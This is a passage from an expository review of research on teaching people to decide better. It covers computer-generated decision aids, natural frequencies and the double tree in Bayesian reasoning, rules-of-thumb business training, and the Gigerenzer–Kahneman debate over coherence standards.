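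An earlier version of the method stopped after the third step and presented the formula as a flowchart. A person had to think of something to look up and then check the chart to see whether the strategy allowed it. Becker and colleagues suspected that people would find step-by-step instructions easier, and tested this with 42 people. They hid the purpose of the game to keep people's own ideas about planning out of the experiment. Participants saw a web of coloured locations and lost 20 cents of their bonus in any round where they clicked a wrong one or stopped too early.

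With step-by-step instructions, 85 per cent of clicks followed the strategy, compared with 69 per cent with the flowchart. The instructions were also quicker to use, at 21 seconds a round compared with 32. The clicks made with the instructions would have earned slightly more in the original game, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had written these instructions by hand, so the experiment tested the format and not the program that produces instructions in that format. The result is also not evidence against fast-and-frugal trees, because those lead a person to a decision, whereas people could only use this flowchart to check a click they had already thought of.

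The second experiment tested computer-generated instructions. Becker and colleagues randomly assigned 109 people to make decisions with or without them, in eight rounds of a road-trip task and eight of a mortgage task. People who received the instructions saw them in red above the task, under a heading that called them advice for earning a high bonus. They were free to ignore them.

In the road-trip task, each hotel search cost 10 dollars. Rooms along the way cost between 30 and 45 dollars, while those in airport cities cost between 260 and 380, except for one at 20. In the mortgage task, people chose among three mortgages, each with separate interest rates for the first year, the next five years and the last 25. They could uncover only three of the nine rates.

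| Result | Without aid | With aid |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the cheapest mortgage | 47% | 81% |
| Mortgage look-ups that followed the strategy | 50% | 83% |
| Road-trip score | 237 | 276 |
| Road-trip look-ups that followed the strategy | 28% | 50% |

The aid had a large effect on mortgage choices. Without it, people picked the cheapest mortgage not much more often than the one third expected by chance. The aid helped less with the road trip, where only half of people's look-ups followed the strategy even with the advice on the screen. In rounds of either task where people departed from the strategy, they most often started by looking up an immediate outcome, such as the first hotel on the route. In about a fifth of these rounds they looked nothing up.

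People who had found the 20-dollar airport hotel in one round were much more likely to check the airports early in the next. They may have learned from success, but the same pattern would appear without any learning, because people who tend to check airports early are also more likely to find the cheap hotel.

### The designer's model

The researchers designed both tasks to reward far-sightedness. The falling-rate mortgage was always the cheapest. Its rates averaged 2.5 per cent in the first year, 1.5 per cent in the next five and 0.5 per cent after that. The rising-rate mortgage had these averages in reverse order, and the constant one stayed at about 1.5 per cent.

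Suppose Sam borrows 100,000 dollars at exactly these rates and, to keep the sums simple, pays only the interest.

| Mortgage | Interest over 31 years | Interest over the first 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Rising rates | 70,500 dollars | 8,000 dollars |
| Constant rate | 46,500 dollars | 9,000 dollars |
| Falling rates | 22,500 dollars | 10,000 dollars |

The aid's strategy is the best one only for the problem that the designer wrote down. If Sam keeps the mortgage to the end, the aid leads to the right choice and saves a great deal of money. But if Sam sells the home after six years, the aid leads to the most expensive mortgage, because it directs Sam to the rates for the last 25 years, which Sam will never pay. Gradual repayment also makes the early rates more important than they were in the experiment, because the debt is largest at the start.

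The scarcity of information was artificial as well. A borrower who can see all nine rates could have a spreadsheet add up the cost of each mortgage, and would need no strategy for choosing which rates to look at. Becker and colleagues prefer to help people decide because doctors and judges must keep the final say for ethical reasons, and because many choices depend on personal values. Those are good reasons to build aids for medical or personal decisions, but they hardly apply to finding the cheapest of three mortgages.

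Heindrich and Lieder chose a more realistic problem, in which a manager must pick one of several projects and can pay experts for their opinions. The experts differ in price and reliability, and the task comes from a decision that a financial institution once faced. Such problems quickly become too large to solve exactly. Even with two experts rating three projects on two criteria, there are 12 possible ratings. Each is either unknown or has a value from 1 to 5, so there are 6¹² (more than 2 billion) states of knowledge.

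The computer therefore plans only one question ahead. It estimates how much each answer would improve the choice if the manager had to decide immediately afterwards, and weighs that against the expert's fee. This shortcut can end the search too early when no single answer could change the choice but two together might, because the computer then assigns no value to asking either question. Even so, about 100 people learned this strategy from an automated tutor and made significantly better use of the experts than two control groups. *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) describes an earlier tutor for problems in which people cannot observe everything that matters.

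### Competence or compliance

Becker and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. People may have understood why the advice worked, perhaps after trying it and seeing that the distant outcomes varied most, or they may have just done as they were told. The researchers doubt that obedience explains the whole result, since they presented the instructions as advice, but they grant that participants often do what they think the experimenter wants. They never took the aid away, so nobody knows whether people would have kept looking at long-term rates without it.

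The experiments with the tutor suggest that people can learn such a strategy well enough to use it alone, at least for a day and on similar problems. They do not show that reading instructions has the same effect. Callaway's participants had to come up with each move themselves and wait after mistakes, while Becker's could read what to do next.

Herzog and Hertwig want boosts to help people exercise their own agency, and instructions that people follow without knowing the reason do little for that. This may not matter for a decision that someone makes once or twice in a lifetime, provided that the aid fits the case. It doesn't fit the case of Sam, who plans to sell after six years and would get the most expensive mortgage by following it. Someone who knew that the advice depends on the length of the last period would see that it doesn't apply here and check the early rates instead.

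## Trials that compare the two approaches directly

Most of the trials described so far compared trained people with untrained ones, or two versions of the same method. They can show that a lesson works, but a teacher with time for only one lesson wants to know which works better. Only a few researchers have taught a normative method to one group and a simpler procedure to another, then given both groups the same test.

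Such a trial is hard to make fair. Suppose a company sends half of its managers to a lecture on cost-benefit analysis, gives the others Sam's card about sunk costs, and tests everyone on sunk costs. The lecturer may have spent ten minutes on sunk costs and the other fifty on opportunity costs and interest rates. If the managers with the card do better, the reason may be that the card is simple, or just that everything on it was in the test. Unequal teaching time or a duller lesson can also skew the comparison. Nobody can remove these differences completely, because much of the appeal of a simple rule is that it takes less time to teach and covers less material.

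### Two routes to the same answer

Researchers have most often compared the two approaches using Bayesian reasoning. At the sepsis clinic, 10 per cent of patients have sepsis, and 80 per cent of those patients and 10 per cent of the others show the symptoms. For a patient with the symptoms, Bayes' theorem gives a chance of sepsis of 0.08/0.17 and natural frequencies give 8/17, both about 47 per cent. But a student who uses the theorem has to remember to weight each percentage by the size of its group, whereas a student who uses natural frequencies does the weighting when dividing 100 imaginary patients into 10 with sepsis and 90 without. The counts of patients with symptoms, 8 and 9, already reflect it.

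Counts lose this advantage when they leave out the base rate. For example, a leaflet might state that 80 out of 100 patients with sepsis and 10 out of 100 patients without it have the symptoms. A reader who treats these numbers like natural frequencies will calculate that a patient with the symptoms has an 80/90, or 89 per cent, chance of having sepsis, however rare sepsis is.

Steib, Büchter and colleagues (2025), in *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, list the mistakes that people typically make with such problems. At the clinic, some of them would produce these answers:

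| Wrong answer | What the person has done |
|---|---|
| 80% | Given the share of sepsis patients who have the symptoms |
| 70% | Subtracted the 10 per cent from the 80 per cent |
| 17% | Given the share of all patients who have the symptoms |
| 10% | Given the share of all patients who have sepsis |
| 8% | Given the share of all patients who have both |

The first mistake is especially dangerous in medicine, because it makes a positive test look far more conclusive than it is. One of Steib and colleagues' problems concerns a prenatal test for Down syndrome. Out of 10,000 pregnancies, 300 are affected. The test is positive for 225 of these and for 485 of the 9,700 unaffected ones, so the chance that a positive result is right is 225 out of 710, or 32 per cent. Someone who makes the first mistake would divide 225 by 300 instead and tell the parents 75 per cent.

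### Remembering the method

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) trained some people to put numbers into Bayes' formula and others to build natural-frequency trees, then tested both groups immediately after training and again months later. Steib and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people often improve more when taught with natural frequencies than with probabilities, particularly when tested some time after the course.

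The delay also mattered in an experiment reported in Ruscio (2003), *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*. In it, 113 students each learned to solve a problem about mammograms with Bayes' theorem, a two-by-two table, a grid of cases or a frequency tree. All had written instructions, a demonstration and time for questions. They then did equally well on new problems, whichever method they had learned, but four weeks later those who had learned the theorem solved fewer problems than the others.

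This comparison is fairly even, since the groups studied the same problem in the same kind of session. The students could understand and apply the formula on the day but could not use it a month later, so their difficulty was remembering it rather than doing the arithmetic, which is the usual complaint. A formula is hard to reconstruct after forgetting which term goes where, but a student who remembers to imagine 100 patients can probably work out the rest.

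### Frequencies without a lesson

Many more experiments have tested people with no training. Typically, half the participants read a problem in probabilities and the other half read it in natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs combined 35 articles of this kind in a 2017 meta-analysis. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that, in this meta-analysis, 4 per cent of answers were correct with probabilities and 24 per cent with natural frequencies.

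The change of format produced six times as many correct answers, but three-quarters of people still got the problem wrong. Weber and colleagues looked at how people failed and found that many turned the frequencies back into probabilities instead of calculating with them. Someone who had read "8 of the 10 patients", for example, might write down 80 per cent and then get stuck. Weber and colleagues suggest that people stick to a familiar method even when an easier one is available. If that is right, ordinary schooling in probability may be part of the problem, and people need to learn to calculate with frequencies as well as read them.

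*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) presented an earlier version of the meta-analysis, covering 30 papers. The advantage of frequencies was smaller when both versions of a problem came with a diagram, or when both used a short form that left less to work out.

Researchers disagree about who benefits. In a study of 342 college students, *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers. Yet *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* (2015), an editorial introducing a collection of papers, mentions an experiment in which grids of natural frequencies helped medical patients with poor numeracy more than others. The two findings are compatible if a picture spares less numerate people some of the reasoning they find difficult. The editorial also mentions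 that brief instruction with natural-frequency trees made intelligence analysts' probability estimates more coherent, meaning more consistent with one another.

### Five groups of students

In the most informative recent trial, Steib and colleagues randomly assigned 515 German students of law and medicine to one of four computer courses, which took 32 minutes on average, or to no course. Every test problem gave the numbers as probabilities, with no diagram, because doctors and lawyers usually see them that way. An answer counted as correct if it was within half a percentage point of the right one.

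One course taught natural frequencies without a diagram. Another taught the probability tree found in German schoolbooks, in which students multiply probabilities along the branches and add up the results. The other two combined natural frequencies with a less familiar diagram.

The first of these, the double tree, is a frequency tree whose branches rejoin. For the sepsis clinic, it splits 100 patients into 10 and 90, then splits the 10 into 8 and 2 and the 90 into 9 and 81. The branches then rejoin according to symptoms, so the 8 and the 9 meet at 17, and the 2 and the 81 meet at 83. A student can read both numbers in the answer, 8 and 17, directly from the diagram. The second diagram, the unit square, represents all the patients as a square and each group as a rectangle whose area is proportional to the group's size.

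The table shows the share of problems that a student with average mathematics grades would solve, according to Steib and colleagues' statistical model. The model uses the same starting level, 15 per cent, for all five groups.

| Course | Right after | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Double tree with natural frequencies | 72% | 57% |
| Probability tree | 58% | 38% |
| Natural frequencies without a diagram | 56% | 34% |
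| Unit square with natural frequencies | 54% | 33% |
| No course | 26% | 25% |

The double tree was clearly the best, and the other three courses did not differ significantly from one another. Natural frequencies alone therefore had no significant advantage over the probabilities taught in school, even after eight weeks, when earlier research suggests they should have. Students taught natural frequencies alone were 30 percentage points ahead of the untaught group on the first day but only 9 points ahead at the end. The double-tree group's lead shrank from 46 points to 32.

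The school course had an advantage of its own, so this result doesn't simply reverse the earlier ones. Its students learned to draw a diagram that most of them already knew, while those in the frequencies-only course had no diagram. Steib and colleagues had also asked experienced teachers to help make the school course as good as possible. A bare formula is a weaker comparison than a well-taught probability tree, so some of the success of natural frequencies in older trials may be due to how the researchers taught the alternative.

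The three courses with natural frequencies are a much fairer test of the diagrams, since the researchers made them alike in almost every other way. Students' notes help to explain the results. Right after the course, 79 per cent of the double-tree group drew the double tree, and 50 per cent still did eight weeks later. For the unit square, the figures were 58 and 22 per cent. The unit square is awkward to draw when a disease affects one person in 200, as in some of the problems. Students who had learned the probability tree kept drawing it, but their scores still fell, so remembering a diagram is not enough if it is of little help.

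Students with better mathematics grades generally learned more, except that on the first day weak and strong students gained about equally from the double tree. The frequencies-only course reduced the most dangerous mistake in the earlier table, answering 80 per cent instead of 47, no more than taking no course did. All three courses with a diagram reduced it further.

### Why the tree helps

Gigerenzer's group explains the effect of natural frequencies by ecological rationality. People have always learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time, and a running count of those cases has the form of natural frequencies. On this view, the format suits the mind because it matches how people learn from experience.

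The rival explanation is that frequencies help by showing nested sets, which are groups contained within larger groups. The 8 patients with sepsis and symptoms are among the 17 with symptoms, who are among the 100. Once people see this nesting, they can solve the problem with ordinary reasoning, and anything else that shows it as clearly should help as much.

Sirota and colleagues (2014), in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, tested the two explanations by looking at differences between people. If the mind handled natural frequencies in a special, effortless way, careful thinkers should have less of an advantage with them. But cognitive ability and a disposition to think analytically predicted success with natural frequencies as well as with probabilities. Scores on a test of cognitive reflection also predicted success equally well whether the problems used counts of whole objects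 or of arbitrary pieces of them, although on the ecological view whole objects should be easier to count. Sirota and colleagues conclude that their results favour nested sets.

The results count against a special faculty for frequencies. They are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that the frequency format suits people, since even a convenient format requires some thinking. In practice the two explanations are hard to separate. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026) describes natural frequencies as both preserving how the cases were sampled and making it easy to see how the part relates to the whole. Brase and Hill's review of what improves Bayesian reasoning, *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* (2015), treats frequencies that follow this natural sampling as the most notable advance of two decades.

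The dispute matters to teachers mainly because it affects which diagrams they should draw. Nested sets would explain why the double tree, which shows both the 8 and the 17, did better than frequencies alone, and why the advantage of frequencies shrinks when both formats come with a diagram. The unit square is a problem for this explanation because it also shows nested sets but did no better than frequencies alone. Steib and colleagues suspect that students found the square too hard to construct.

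The tree's success supports each approach only in part. The tree leads people to the answer that Bayes' theorem defines as right, but its inventors arrived at it by asking what form of information suits the mind. It uses the base rate and both symptom rates, just as the formula does, so it is not a heuristic, and its success is no evidence that people can safely ignore information. It does show that an easier procedure can be worth teaching even when it produces the same answer as the formula.

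### Two drawers or a ledger

In business, a simple rule usually gives a different answer from the full method. Drexler, Fischer and Schoar (*Keeping It Simple*, 2014) compared teaching the two to clients of ADOPEM, a bank in the Dominican Republic that lends to small businesses. Most were women who ran shops, beauty salons or food stalls, and 60 per cent of the businesses had no employees. They randomly assigned 402 clients to be offered a course in standard accounting, 404 to be offered a course in rules of thumb, and 387 to be offered no course.

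The accounting course taught people to record sales and expenses every day, add them up each month, keep track of debts and calculate profit. The other course taught people to keep business and household money in separate drawers or purses, and to move money between them only with a written IOU. It also taught them to pay themselves a fixed salary and to estimate profit from the change in the business's cash over the month.

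Suppose a shopkeeper starts the month with 8,000 pesos in the business drawer and ends it with 9,500, plus an IOU for 1,000 pesos her household took out. Her estimated profit, after her salary, is 2,500 pesos. The estimate takes a minute, but it can be badly wrong. If she had spent 3,000 pesos on extra stock that is still on the shelf, her estimate would be a loss of 500 pesos. The accounting course covered the difference between cash and profit, which she would need to understand here.

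Drexler and colleagues surveyed the clients at least a year after the courses. The table shows the results for those who still had a business. The effects are in percentage points relative to clients with no course. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large between the courses if they were equally effective.

| Outcome | No course | Effect of accounting | Effect of rules of thumb | Probability by chance |
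|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates business and personal cash | 71% | 0 | +8 | 0.01 |
| Keeps accounting records | 58% | +4 | +11 | 0.10 |
| Separates business and personal accounts | 50% | +3 | +12 | 0.10 |
| Sets aside cash for business expenses | 48% | +7 | +12 | 0.19 |
| Calculates revenue formally | 72% | +2 | +6 | 0.24 |
| Makes at least one reporting error | 50% | –4 | –9 | 0.16 |

The last row checks whether people had told the interviewer what she wanted to hear. Drexler and colleagues counted an error when, for example, someone reported higher sales in a bad week than in a good one. It is harder to fake a drop in these errors than to claim to keep two drawers.

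Every effect in the table favours the rules of thumb. The effects of attending the rules-of-thumb course are larger than the table shows, because only 43 per cent of the people offered it came to any of it. If the course did nothing for those who stayed away, a gain of 11 points across everyone offered it means a gain of about 25 points among those who came.

The evidence that the rules-of-thumb course was better than the accounting course is less solid. The rules of thumb had a statistically significant effect on the combined index of business practices (0.14) and the accounting course did not (0.07), but a difference of that size between the two effects would arise by chance about one time in five. The margin of error for accounting runs from roughly –0.05 to 0.19, so the accounting course may have done nothing, or may have worked as well as the rules of thumb.

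The courses did differ significantly in their effect on revenue. In bad weeks, sales were 979 pesos (about 28 dollars) higher with the rules of thumb than with no course, and 660 pesos lower with accounting. But Drexler and colleagues urge caution. The effect of the rules of thumb on revenue is significant only with an adjustment for how much each business sold at the start. People also decided for themselves what counted as a bad week, and a course on money may have changed how they judged this.

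Storms and flooding after the courses drove many people out of business or out of the country. The researchers reached 87 per cent of the clients, and 78 per cent of those still had a business. If the missing clients had done even slightly worse after the rules-of-thumb course and slightly better without a course, the gain on the revenue index would fall from 0.09 to about 0.01. The gain in business practices remains under much more pessimistic assumptions. Some of the extra revenue may also have come from competitors, since businesses sold a little less when the bank had trained others nearby in the same trade.

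### Who needed the simple version

The gap between the courses was largest among people who started with few skills. Among those without a high school education or earlier financial training, the share who made reporting errors was 12 percentage points lower with rules of thumb than with accounting. Among the better educated, the accounting course reduced errors at least as much as the rules of thumb did. Clients whose business practices had been in the worst quarter reported lower sales if they took the accounting course than if they took no course. Drexler and colleagues could not tell whether these clients had wasted time on methods they could not manage or had become more realistic about what they earned.

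Drexler and colleagues had planned to look at these groups before they collected the final data, which makes it less likely that they picked out chance results. Still, they made many comparisons among fairly small groups. The results suggest that a course has to suit the people who take it, and the researchers do not recommend simple courses for everyone. They also ask whether people who learn only rules of thumb will find it harder to adjust when circumstances change, but they could not test this with their survey a year later.

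Teaching time does not explain the result. Both courses met for three hours a week, the accounting course for six weeks and the rules-of-thumb course for five, and attendance was similar. The first three classes, on saving, spending and debt, were the same in both courses, so the comparison is between nine hours of accounting and six hours of rules of thumb.

A bigger difficulty is that the courses differed in content. The rules-of-thumb course concentrated on separating business money from household money, and two of the outcomes in the table measure exactly that. The accounting course had to cover debts, fixed costs and monthly totals as well. To test whether more repetition would have helped, Drexler and colleagues sent trainers to visit about 80 people from each course at work. They found no clear improvement and regard this as weak evidence that simplicity itself made the difference.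 But the groups were small, and a few visits may not make up for a crowded course.

The drawers may also work because they discourage people from spending business money, an effect that has little to do with simplicity. A woman who keeps her takings in a separate drawer, and must write an IOU to touch them, is less likely to spend next week's stock money on dinner. Her relatives may also find it harder to ask for the money. A ledger only records such spending. To separate this effect from simplicity, researchers could also give the drawers to people in an accounting course.

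### Conventional financial education

Drexler and colleagues describe other conventional courses that did better than their accounting course. In a trial by Karlan and Valdivia, small business owners who learned basic finance knew more and reported better practices, though the effects on sales were mixed. A course in Tanzania improved men's businesses but did little for women's. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, training improved young entrepreneurs' practices but seemed to improve business performance only among those who were already more skilled. That last result resembles the pattern among the better-educated Dominican clients.

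Kaiser and colleagues (2022) found gains from conventional teaching in a meta-analysis of financial education. This is a good reason not to conclude from the Dominican trial that principles are useless to ordinary people. That trial had about 400 people per group, a third of whom dropped out of the main analysis, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The meta-analysis does not contradict the case for rules of thumb either. An average gain over untaught people does not show how much the same people would have gained from a simpler course in the same time. Only a trial that offers both courses can show this, and such trials are far rarer than trials of a single course. A bank that already runs a conventional course has some reason to keep it for clients who can follow it, and to try the drawers with the rest.

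### Training doctors

*On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (Gigerenzer, 2015) reports on 160 gynaecologists who had to work out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. When given probabilities, 21 per cent got it right. After learning to translate the probabilities into natural frequencies, 87 per cent did.

Practice can hardly explain all of the doctors' improvement, since Steib and colleagues' untaught students improved by only 11 points. But the figures compare the doctors with their own earlier performance, not with doctors who spent the same time learning the formula. In Ruscio's experiment, students who had learned the formula did just as well on the day of the lesson. The gynaecologists' results show that a short lesson can fill a serious gap in medical training, but they don't show whether a different lesson would have filled it too.

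In trauma triage, a doctor has to judge how badly a patient is injured and where the patient should go for treatment, with no time to calculate anything. Mohan and colleagues compared educational apps with a game meant to retune the heuristics that physicians use for these judgments.

Suppose a doctor has come to associate severe injuries with car crashes. An old man who has fallen in his kitchen may be hurt just as badly, but he doesn't fit that picture. The doctor can learn from an app which signs call for a transfer to a trauma centre and still not think of them when the old man arrives. A game could retune the doctor's judgment by showing many such patients, until the doctor's idea of a severely injured patient changes. The doctor still judges by quick resemblance, but now compares each patient with a better set of examples. This differs from teaching take-the-best or handing out a checklist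 because the doctor doesn't get a new rule.

Comparing a game with an app cannot isolate the effect of retuning, however. Even with equal time, the two groups would not be equally attentive, and doctors who enjoy a game may learn more from it whatever it teaches. The game and the app can also differ in their cases and feedback. Morewedge and colleagues' trial of a game against a video had the same problem. A cleaner test would compare two equally absorbing games, one that retrains doctors' sense of what a severe injury looks like and one that teaches the official criteria for transfer.

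Researchers also have to count false alarms along with misses when they score the decisions, as with the bank tree. A doctor who starts to transfer more of the badly injured patients, but also many more of the others, may have learned only to be more cautious.

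## Which standard decides what counts as an error

Researchers must decide what counts as a better answer before they can say that one lesson works better than another. Psychologists use two kinds of standard. Coherence requires a person's beliefs and choices to be consistent with one another under the rules of logic, probability theory and expected utility. Correspondence requires them to fit the world, so that forecasts are accurate, patients recover and businesses make money.

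Coherent beliefs can be less accurate than incoherent ones. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) imagine someone who is 99 per cent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and gives a 1 per cent chance that it does. These beliefs are coherent because the probabilities add up to 100 per cent. A similar belief led the South African government to withhold treatment, which resulted in an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that HIV causes AIDS and gives a 1 per cent chance that it does not is incoherent, but much closer to the truth.

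The choice of standard affects the choice of remedy. If the standard is coherence, anyone who breaks a rule of probability has made a mistake, and the obvious remedy is to teach the rule. If the standard is correspondence, breaking the rule is a problem only when it leads to worse results, and a heuristic that ignores half the information is worth teaching if its answers are accurate. Gigerenzer reports in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* that supporters of nudges, who doubt that training can cure the errors, compare these errors to stable visual illusions.

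### The Linda problem

The two traditions argued about the standard largely through a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. It describes Linda as an outspoken and very bright woman who majored in philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Participants judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

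- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

About 85 per cent of people choose the second option. This is another example of the conjunction fallacy. With *T* for bank teller and *F* for feminist, the conjunction rule is

$$P(T\text{ and }F)=P(T)\times P(F\mid T)\le P(T)$$

If there is a 5 per cent chance that Linda is a bank teller, and a 90 per cent chance that she is a feminist if she is a bank teller, the chance that she is both is 4.5 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman explained the error by representativeness, since Linda looks more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller.

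Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argued that most so-called errors of this kind do not violate probability theory. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, accused him of misrepresenting their work, and Gigerenzer (1996) replied in the same journal issue with *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*.

One of his objections concerned single events. Frequentist statisticians define probability as how often something happens in a long series of cases. Linda is one person, so for them the question has no answer and nobody can get it wrong. Kahneman and Tversky found this far too permissive. If a surgeon tells patients he is 99 per cent sure they will recover, and only 75 per cent of them do, they have good reason to be upset. The conjunction rule also applies without numbers, since Linda cannot be a feminist bank teller without being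 a bank teller. Most people also preferred to bet on "feminist bank teller", although that bet can win only if a bet on "bank teller" wins too. This is the best argument for calling the answer an error, because those people gave up chances of winning and got nothing in return.

Gigerenzer answered that people largely stop making such mistakes when researchers ask about frequencies, even in a similar problem about dice. That helps explain when people choose the worse bet, but it does not make the bet sensible. The philosopher Peter Vranas concludes in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* that Gigerenzer's position was less extreme than his opponents thought. On this reading, Gigerenzer accepts that there are standards for judging single cases but complains that researchers took one for granted.

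Gigerenzer had a better argument about language. "Probable" can mean "plausible", and a feminist bank teller may well make the more plausible story. In studies he cites, 20 to 50 per cent of people seemed to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist. For them the second option, a feminist bank teller, is the right answer, because the figures above give it a 4.5 per cent chance and a bank teller who is not a feminist 0.5 per cent. Another 10 to 20 per cent seemed to read the second option as "if Linda is a bank teller, she is active in the feminist movement". People who work out what a speaker probably means are reasoning well. But even the highest estimates add up to only 70 per cent, and 85 per cent chose the second option. The rest may have taken "probable" to mean "plausible", though this cannot explain the bets, because they did not use the word.

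Gigerenzer's wider complaint was that researchers choose a rule first and then invent a story around it, without asking what the story means to people. Arkes and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest takes nothing from the fruit basket because only one apple is left, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Although he is only being polite, he breaks a standard rule of consistent choice, that an extra option should not reverse a preference between the others. Treating "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different options saves the rule, but only someone who knows about table manners would think to do that. A rule may well hold everywhere, but researchers need to find out how people see the options before they decide that someone has broken it.

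### Counting instead of judging

The two sides also disagreed about when the errors occur. If researchers ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, the share of people who break the rule drops to 20 per cent or less. Kahneman and Tversky had found this effect themselves in 1983. They asked about men in a health survey who had suffered a heart attack, and about those who had suffered one and were also over 55. When people estimated percentages, 65 per cent of them gave the second group the higher figure, compared with 25 per cent when they estimated how many of 100 men belonged to each group.

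Kahneman and Tversky thought that counts help people see that one group is contained in the other. If so, counts should not help people who consider only one of the groups. They told Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women who fit Linda's description. Of the 36 students who estimated both how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, 64 per cent obeyed the rule that the second number cannot exceed the first. Two other groups, of 33 and 31 students, each estimated only one of the numbers. The typical estimate was 13 to 20 for bank tellers and more than 50 for feminist bank tellers.

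Gigerenzer replied that nobody in the separate groups had contradicted themselves, because nobody had judged both. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to saying that a trial cannot show one drug to be better than another because no patient took both. Their view is more useful to a teacher, because outside the laboratory people usually judge one thing at a time. A manager might estimate in March how likely a project is to run late, and in May how likely it is to run late because of a supplier, without comparing the two figures. Expressing both estimates as counts would not help her unless she thought of all late projects when she judged those delayed by a supplier. However, the experiment was small and tested only one story.

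Counts have mixed effects on other errors too. In a study of students' knowledge of psychology, 72 per cent of the answers were right. The students were 81 per cent sure of each answer on average, but guessed they had got only 63 per cent right overall. Asking for a total replaced overconfidence with an equally large underestimate. In an experiment on base rates by Gigerenzer's own group, people drew the cases at random themselves, but their estimates still missed the Bayesian answers by 7 to 16 percentage points.

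In another experiment, people diagnosed 250 patients with one of two diseases and learned after each guess whether they were right. One disease was three times as common as the other. According to Kahneman and Tversky, people then judged how likely each disease was, given a symptom, as if the diseases were equally common. Gigerenzer pointed out that the original researchers had described the base rate as "not ignored, only underused". Either way, seeing the cases one by one did not teach people to use the base rate fully.

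Gigerenzer's last main charge was that representativeness is too vague to explain anything. When people give the base rate too little weight, a researcher can attribute the error to representativeness. When they give it too much, the researcher can say that they anchored on it. Because this kind of explanation fits either result, it can't predict which will occur, and a teacher cannot use it to find out which problems need a lesson. Kahneman and Tversky replied that researchers can measure representativeness. They had asked some people to rank occupations or fields of study by how closely a person resembled the typical member, and others to rank them by how likely the person was to belong to each. The two rankings were nearly identical. This is good evidence that people judged by resemblance in that task, but it doesn't show when they will do so in others, which Gigerenzer wanted a theory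 to predict.

### How far apart the two sides are

By the end of the exchange, both sides accepted that counts often reduce errors but do not always remove them. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that the disagreement had less psychological substance "than meets the eye". The philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop argued in 2002 that the core claims of the two traditions conflict much less than their rhetoric does. People can make systematic errors on some problems and still have heuristics that work well on many others.

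Gigerenzer thought the main difference was in research strategy, because he wanted models of how people think instead of more lists of errors. Gigerenzer (2018) is no more conciliatory, and complains that behavioural economists treated departures from rational choice theory as flaws in the mind "rather than in the theory". Herzog and Hertwig accept rational choice theory as a standard only in small worlds. They grant that heuristics can lead to errors, but say that treating mental illusions as the rule "borders on caricature". Kahneman and Tversky had earlier accused Gigerenzer of refuting a caricature of their views.

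Whether incoherence is a fault in itself remains in dispute. One way to make progress is to ask whether coherent people do better.

### Whether coherence pays

Mathematics gives coherence some support. Suppose Sam says the chance of rain tomorrow is 90 per cent and the chance of a dry day is 30 per cent. The table shows the Brier scores for this forecast and two coherent ones, with lower scores being better.

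| Chance of rain, chance of a dry day | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 30% | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 80%, 20% | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 10%, 90% | 1.62 | 0.02 |

The forecast of 80 and 20 per cent is more accurate than Sam's whether or not it rains. In general, for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible case. But the forecast in the last row is also coherent, and if it rains it is far less accurate than Sam's. So Sam can gain accuracy by correcting an inconsistency, but someone else whose probabilities are consistent may still be much less accurate than Sam.

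Coherence can also have a drawback. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* gives the example of someone who chooses between cars by price, or by safety if the prices differ by less than 1,000 dollars.

| Car | Price | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 19,000 dollars | 4 stars |
| B | 18,600 dollars | 2.5 stars |
| C | 17,800 dollars | 1 star |

This buyer's preferences are circular, because the buyer prefers A to B and B to C for being safer at a similar price, but prefers C to A for being 1,200 dollars cheaper. A buyer who always took the cheapest car would be consistent, but would give up three stars of safety to save a dollar. Weighing price against safety would avoid both faults, but the buyer would have to decide how many dollars a star is worth. Similarly, a person who learns several heuristics can use each one in the environment it suits and become more accurate, but may give different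 answers to the same question on different days.

To judge whether cost-benefit rules deserve to be a standard, Larrick, Nisbett and Morgan (1993), in *Who Uses the Cost-Benefit Rules of Choice?*, studied who follows them. If the rules are right, the people who follow them should, on the whole, be better at thinking and do better in life. According to Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2020), in *Decision-Making Competence*, the study linked training to recognizing that the sunk-cost rule applies and using it. That link does not show that people who use the rule are better off.

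Cognitive ability is an unreliable guide to which rules are right. In experiments with over 900 people, Stanovich and West found that people who considered how likely the evidence would be if a hypothesis were false had higher cognitive ability, but people who thought base rates relevant did not. Bayes' theorem requires both pieces of information, so if we judged rules by whether more able people follow them, we would accept only part of the theorem.

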